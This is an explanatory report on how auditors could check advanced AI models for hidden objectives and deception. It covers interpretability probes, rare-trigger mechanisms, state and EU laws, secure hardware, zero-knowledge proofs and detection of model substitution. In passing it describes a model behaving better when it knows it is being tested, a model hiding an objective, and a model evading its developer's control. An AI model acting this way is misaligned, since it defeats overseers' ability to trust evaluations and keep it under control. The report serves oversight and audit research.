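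Probes can reveal things that the output doesn't. Seth and Sankarapu describe a study of reasoning models in which a probe found strong signs of refusal during the reasoning, which then dropped sharply before the final answer. Someone who saw only the answer would not know that the model had come close to refusing.

### Does finding one mechanism rule out others?

Boxo and colleagues looked for more than one direction that encodes deception. They trained a probe, removed its direction from the activations, trained another on what remained, and repeated the process. They found 20 directions in a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 in two larger models. Kumar also rejects the idea that deception has a single direction. In the Gemma models, probes limited to one dimension scored only 0.61 to 0.80, while probes with five or more dimensions consistently recovered the signal.

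If an auditor found the first of these directions and the developer deleted it, dozens of others could still carry the information. They may not all affect the model's behaviour, since a model can contain information without using it. But finding the first direction does not show how many others there are.

Proving that no other mechanism exists is harder than finding one that works, because an auditor has to rule out every alternative. He et al. measured how much harder. They could certify that at most three heads are needed by finding one set of three that works. To certify that no smaller set is enough, they had to test every head individually, which took about 1,000 interventions per model, and then every pair, which took between 100,000 and 300,000. They certified all 118 claims of this kind. A model with 336 heads has 56,280 pairs but about 6.3 million groups of three, so ruling out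 every group of three would take more than 12 million interventions, at roughly two per group.

This approach requires a complete list of candidates. Attention heads are easy to list, but a layer has infinitely many directions, and a mechanism might not correspond to a direction. An auditor can instead disable the known mechanism and see how much of the behaviour remains. When He and colleagues removed the refusal direction, the models refused at most 1.4% of the harmful requests. Any other refusal mechanism that was still working therefore had little effect on such requests.

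The result covers only the inputs the researchers tried and, as He and colleagues point out, access to every weight doesn't remove that limit. A mechanism that responds only to a rare trigger may leave nothing unusual in the activations for other inputs, so an auditor could record every activation in a million conversations and still miss it if none contained the trigger.

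## Can auditors supply the evidence that laws ask for?

Auditors can supply most of the evidence that the main American state laws on advanced AI require. Those laws require developers to publish safety plans and report on them, and Illinois also requires an outside check that they comply. None of the laws requires proof that a model has no hidden objective. Some researchers argue that laws already presume such proof, which auditors could not supply with any access they have today.

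### How much access is enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit needs more than access to inputs and outputs, which Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue is the minimum. These claims are compatible, and the two groups disagree mainly about how much more access an auditor should normally get.

Cen and Alur consider four things a developer could show an auditor: the training data, the training procedure, the design of the untrained model, and the trained model. None of the first three is enough on its own to show how the trained model behaves, because the same data, procedure or design can produce many models that behave differently. Examining them can still expose bad decisions. For example, around 2017, one of the scoring rules in Facebook's News Feed gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like", which unintentionally promoted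 emotional content. An auditor who saw this rule might have questioned it, but couldn't have worked out from the rule alone what users would see.

Auditors can see how a system behaves only by examining the trained model, and querying the model is the least intrusive way to do so. Cen and Alur compare querying to crash-testing a car without inspecting its parts. Without learning trade secrets, an auditor can reuse the same queries after a developer changes the model's design and can test situations that have not yet arisen.

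They also claim that the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice, whereas human recruiters could misreport their preferences in an audit. Evidence on evaluation awareness counts against this, because at least one model behaved much better when told it was being tested. Query access is also not always the minimum an auditor needs, since Chen and colleagues discovered mainly by reading code that 25 named modules had no effect on a system's decisions.

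Casper and colleagues object that queries don't let an auditor study a system's parts separately, and that behavioural results can mislead. A system may pass a simple statistical test for discrimination even though its reasoning is biased, and a developer who knows the test questions can correct the system's answers to them without correcting the flaw. Asking a language model to explain its decisions doesn't solve the problem, because its explanations tend not to match its actual reasoning.

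To illustrate what internal access adds, they imagine an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. Queries can only provide examples in which it doesn't seem to. With access to the activations, the auditor could try to train a classifier to tell conservative users from liberal ones. If this proved impossible, the model would have no information about users' politics to pander with, which would be stronger evidence that it doesn't pander. But a capable model that has just read "I'm a conservative" will almost certainly represent that fact somewhere, so the test would rarely clear a model. A successful classifier wouldn't show that the model panders, either.

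Cen and Alur accept that queries can't reveal a developer's intentions or whether it follows good practice, and that some audits need more access. But they think full access to the development process is often unnecessary, because auditors can't tailor a widely used procedure to every system. Casper and colleagues want access to increase with the level of scrutiny, and want auditors to disclose what access they had in every audit.

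### Who has to prove what?

A law can also determine an audit's result by stating what the auditor should presume. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical test that starts from a presumption and abandons it only if the evidence is strong enough. If the law presumes that a system complies, the auditor has to prove otherwise, so the developer gains nothing by providing more evidence. The opposite presumption gives the developer a reason to cooperate.

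Suppose a law says that a model may fail at most 1% of the time, and an auditor runs 300 independent tests. The usual 5% error level gives these verdicts:

| Failures in 300 tests | Verdict if the law presumes compliance | Verdict if the law presumes non-compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Complies | Complies |
| 1 to 6 | Complies | Does not comply |
| 7 or more | Does not comply | Does not comply |

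With one to six failures, the evidence is too weak to overturn either presumption, so the verdict depends only on which presumption applies. The same is true when a model conceals an objective perfectly, however many tests the auditor runs.

Legislators have overlooked this point before. New York City's Local Law 144 requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools, and the city's rules call for enough data to make the results "statistically significant". Cen and Alur point out that the rules don't specify what the auditor should presume. A significant result can only be evidence against a presumption, so an auditor who presumes that a tool is fair can't get a significant result in its favour, however much data they collect.

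### What California and Illinois require

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. It places its heaviest duties on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the unofficial copy in AGORA's database of AI laws, *California SB 53* (2025), large developers must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from their internal use of their models.

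The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. One listed cause is a model evading its developer's or user's control. Developers also have to report certain incidents in which a model deceives them to get around their controls. A model with a hidden objective might do these things, but the law doesn't mention hidden objectives or require anyone to prove that a model has none.

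SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit. It forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those made reasonably and in good faith. An analysis for the California Assembly called the bill a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of such developers, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). By contrast, the laws of California and New York, and parts of the EU's AI Act, generally leave developers to assess themselves and disclose the results, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). The Illinois audit duty starts in January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, 2026), which leaves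 about a year and a half to build up the necessary expertise (MultiState, *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*).

This paragraph describes the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates final passage, so the signed Act may differ. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's section on safety frameworks and reports. The developer pays for the audit, but neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The developer must then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report,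 and send the redacted report to the state's emergency agency and attorney general.

Much of this audit compares the developer's conduct with its own promises. If the developer's framework commits it to testing every new model for hidden objectives, the auditor can check whether it ran the tests and acted on the results. Without that commitment, the developer might pass the audit even if nobody had tested its models for hidden objectives.

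The section of the bill that the audit covers also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor could argue that checking a statement such as "this model will not evade our control" requires access to the model, perhaps including its activations. The developer could reply that it made the statement reasonably and in good faith, which the bill allows as a defence. The bill's provisions on the auditor's access don't mention queries or weights, so the auditor and developer would have to settle what is "reasonably necessary".

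### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring or policing, and for general-purpose models. For high-risk uses, it requires risk management, technical documentation, logs and human oversight. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) explain in *Can AI be Auditable?* that in certain cases an independent organisation called a notified body assesses whether the system complies. The notified body examines the documents and the development process, and may test the system.

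Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to evaluate those models, including by trying to make them fail, and to assess and reduce the risks. Seth and Sankarapu judge that outputs and documents are the kinds of evidence accepted under Article 55, and that the accompanying code of practice relies on behavioural evidence.

The EU's Digital Services Act already gives auditors of the largest online platforms access to source code and all relevant data, as Tlaie and Farrell (2025) point out in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*. They want similar access for outside evaluators of general-purpose AI, whose present methods they liken to asking a machine whether it is safe. They claim that internal access would reveal harmful capabilities however a model is deployed, but this is too optimistic for mechanisms that respond only to a rare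 trigger.

### Do 21 instruments demand the impossible?

Seth and Sankarapu argue that laws and other governance documents presume evidence that auditors can't provide. They examined 21 of these documents and judged what level of access an auditor would need to produce the evidence each one accepts. They then compared this with the access that independent evaluators routinely had under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, mostly tested behaviour and had some internal information about a subset of models.

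| Rating | Meaning | Instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Green and amber | Evaluators can routinely check some claims | 1 (Singapore) |
| Amber | Evaluators could check the claims in part, given special arrangements for access | 16 |
| Red | Evaluators would need access that they don't generally have | 3 (SB 53, a vetoed Californian bill and the EU's rules for high-risk systems) |
| None | Not rated | 1 (a UN resolution) |

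Singapore did best because its testing scheme focuses on properties visible in a system's outputs, such as bias and robustness to specified inputs. The mismatch between what laws ask for and what auditors can supply is clearer in the EU's Article 14, which requires human overseers to be able to interpret a system's output correctly. Seth and Sankarapu observe that the article doesn't specify how accurate an interpretation must be or how to check it. A developer could provide a picture of which words a model attended to, but this might not explain the model's answer.

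The legal texts only partly support the broader argument. Seth and Sankarapu list the absence of hidden objectives among the claims that SB 53 requires, but the law contains no such requirement. Their more detailed explanation is that the law relies on developers being able to assess catastrophic risks well enough to make their reports meaningful. This is a fair criticism of how much the public can learn from the reports, but it doesn't show that the law requires impossible proof. They also say that SB 53 has no civil penalties, but it allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 was one of only four instruments, out of 21, that they checked against the original legal texts.

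The ratings don't consistently follow the stated method either. Under that method, an instrument should be rated green if evaluators already have the level of access it assumes. Nine instruments assume only behavioural access, which evaluators have, yet eight of these are rated amber and the other is Singapore's. The ratings seem to depend on which claims Seth and Sankarapu believe the instruments involve. They report that their conclusion holds when they change the disputed ratings, but they keep the same assumption about the claims when they do so.

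Their warning about weak evidence doesn't depend on the ratings. A developer can comply with SB 53 by reporting that it assessed the risk of losing control of a model and found that risk low. If the assessment relied on behavioural tests, readers may take the report as stronger evidence about hidden objectives than it is.

### A proposed audit of the internals

Seth and Sankarapu don't think internal methods can close the gap yet. They propose a voluntary trial in which a developer backs a claim, such as "the model refuses to help make biological weapons", with three kinds of internal evidence as well as refusal rates:

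- a probe that predicts whether a request calls for refusal and scores at least 0.95, where guessing scores 0.5
- an experiment that identifies parts whose removal greatly reduces refusals
- a comparison showing that the probe's direction or the relevant circuit appeared during safety training

An outside verifier would try to reproduce the evidence within a fixed computing budget, such as one day on a single Nvidia H100 chip, and publish the result even if the attempt failed.

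This would be better evidence than a refusal rate alone, but a developer could meet all three conditions with a misleading explanation. The probe might fail on a new style of text, and the parts whose removal stops refusals might only relay a decision made earlier. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that a developer could train a model to produce neat evidence that has little to do with its behaviour in use. They hope this will be harder with three kinds of evidence than with one.

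The trial is also limited to claims that the verifier can check on a set of test cases, such as the claim that a model refuses weapons requests. This leaves out the hardest question, whether a model has a hidden objective, because nobody knows which cases would reveal one. Seth and Sankarapu say that if the trial fails, governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to support.

### Inspecting weights without copying them

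Developers resist internal access partly because anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Casper and colleagues describe ways to reduce this risk. Auditors can work in a secure room at the company, as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency do at nuclear sites. Contracts and professional rules can penalise leaks, as they do in financial auditing. Auditors can also send their analyses to the developer's servers and receive only the results. In one version, they first develop their tests on a mock model that they can examine freely, then submit them to be run on the real one.

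Even the results of an audit can reveal weights. If an auditor can choose the activations that enter a layer and see the layer's output before any non-linear step, they can set the first activation to 1 and the rest to 0 to reveal every weight attached to the first. Repeating this for each activation reveals all the layer's weights. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a procedure in which developers can object to particular requests and someone else rules on the objection.

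### Secure hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor, designed so that even the computer's owner can't read or alter what happens inside. An audit could use one as follows:

1. The developer loads the encrypted weights, and the auditor loads a test program that the developer has checked for leaks.
2. The hardware calculates a hash of the weights and another of the program. A hash is a short fingerprint that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single weight.
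3. The program runs, and the hardware signs the result and both hashes with a secret key.
4. The auditor checks the signature and the hashes.

If the hardware is secure, the signature proves that this program gave this result on these weights. It doesn't prove that customers use a model with the same weights, or that the program measures anything relevant to safety. If the program runs a probe that fails on unfamiliar subjects, the signed score will be as misleading as an unsigned one.

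Model size is another limit. Seth and Sankarapu estimate that probes and small-scale interventions are feasible in such environments for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For models with 405 billion or more, they say that running the model securely in current environments would add prohibitive costs.

### Proofs that hide the weights

A zero-knowledge proof uses mathematics instead of trusted hardware. It lets a developer prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. The developer first publishes a commitment, which fixes the model's weights without disclosing them, and then proves that a result came from those weights.

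A toy model with two secret weights, 6 and 3, shows how an auditor can check a calculation without seeing the weights. The developer publishes the remainders when 5⁶ and 5³ are divided by 23, which are 8 and 10. The auditor sends the input (2, 3), and the developer replies with 2 × 6 + 3 × 3 = 21. The auditor then divides two numbers by 23 and compares the remainders:

- 8² × 10³, calculated from the published numbers and the input, leaves 14.
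- 5²¹, calculated from the developer's reply, also leaves 14.

They agree because 8 and 10 stand for 5⁶ and 5³, so the first number stands for 5 to the power 2 × 6 + 3 × 3. If the developer had replied 20, the second remainder would have been 12, and the auditor would have detected the error.

With numbers this small, anyone could find the weights by trying every possibility. Practical systems use very large numbers and add random numbers to the commitments. Anyone could also work out the toy model's weights from its replies, since the input (1, 0) would produce the reply 6. A full zero-knowledge proof can hide the individual replies too, and prove only that the model refused, say, at least 990 of 1,000 test requests.

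Such a proof would show that the developer had calculated the refusal count correctly. But the 1,000 requests might be too easy, or the model might have recognised them as a test. The auditor should also choose the requests after the developer has committed to the weights, because a developer that knew them beforehand could train the model to refuse those particular requests.

Producing a zero-knowledge proof takes far more computation than producing the model's answer, which is a serious obstacle. A language model performs billions of operations for each token, and steps such as replacing negative numbers with zero are harder to prove than sums. Seth and Sankarapu leave the use of zero-knowledge methods in their proposed audits as an open question.

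### Is the service running the audited model?

An audit is of little use to customers if the company then serves them a different model. Cen and Alur list ensuring that audit evidence reflects the system people actually use as an open problem. An auditor who can still query the audited model, or has a record of its output probabilities, can statistically compare it with the public service.

Suppose the audited model answers "yes" to a certain question 70% of the time, and the service secretly runs a model that answers "yes" 60% of the time. One reply is very weak evidence of which model is running, so the auditor has to ask the question many times. The auditor needs at least 133 replies on average to show, at the 5% error level, that the service is not running the audited model, according to a formula by He and colleagues. If the other model answers "yes" 69% of the time, the minimum rises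 to about 12,700. Using many different questions helps, because the models may differ more on some than on others.

If the service differs from the audited model, the audit results may not apply to it. The difference doesn't prove that the company is cheating, since the company may have compressed the weights to save money, changed how randomly the model picks its words, or added hidden instructions. Finding no difference is weaker evidence, because the company could use the audited model only for queries it recognises as the auditor's.

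Secure hardware could help detect model substitution. If the service ran in a trusted environment and sent a signed hash of the weights with every reply, customers could check that each answer came from the audited model. They would still have to rely on the audit for any claim about what that model might do.
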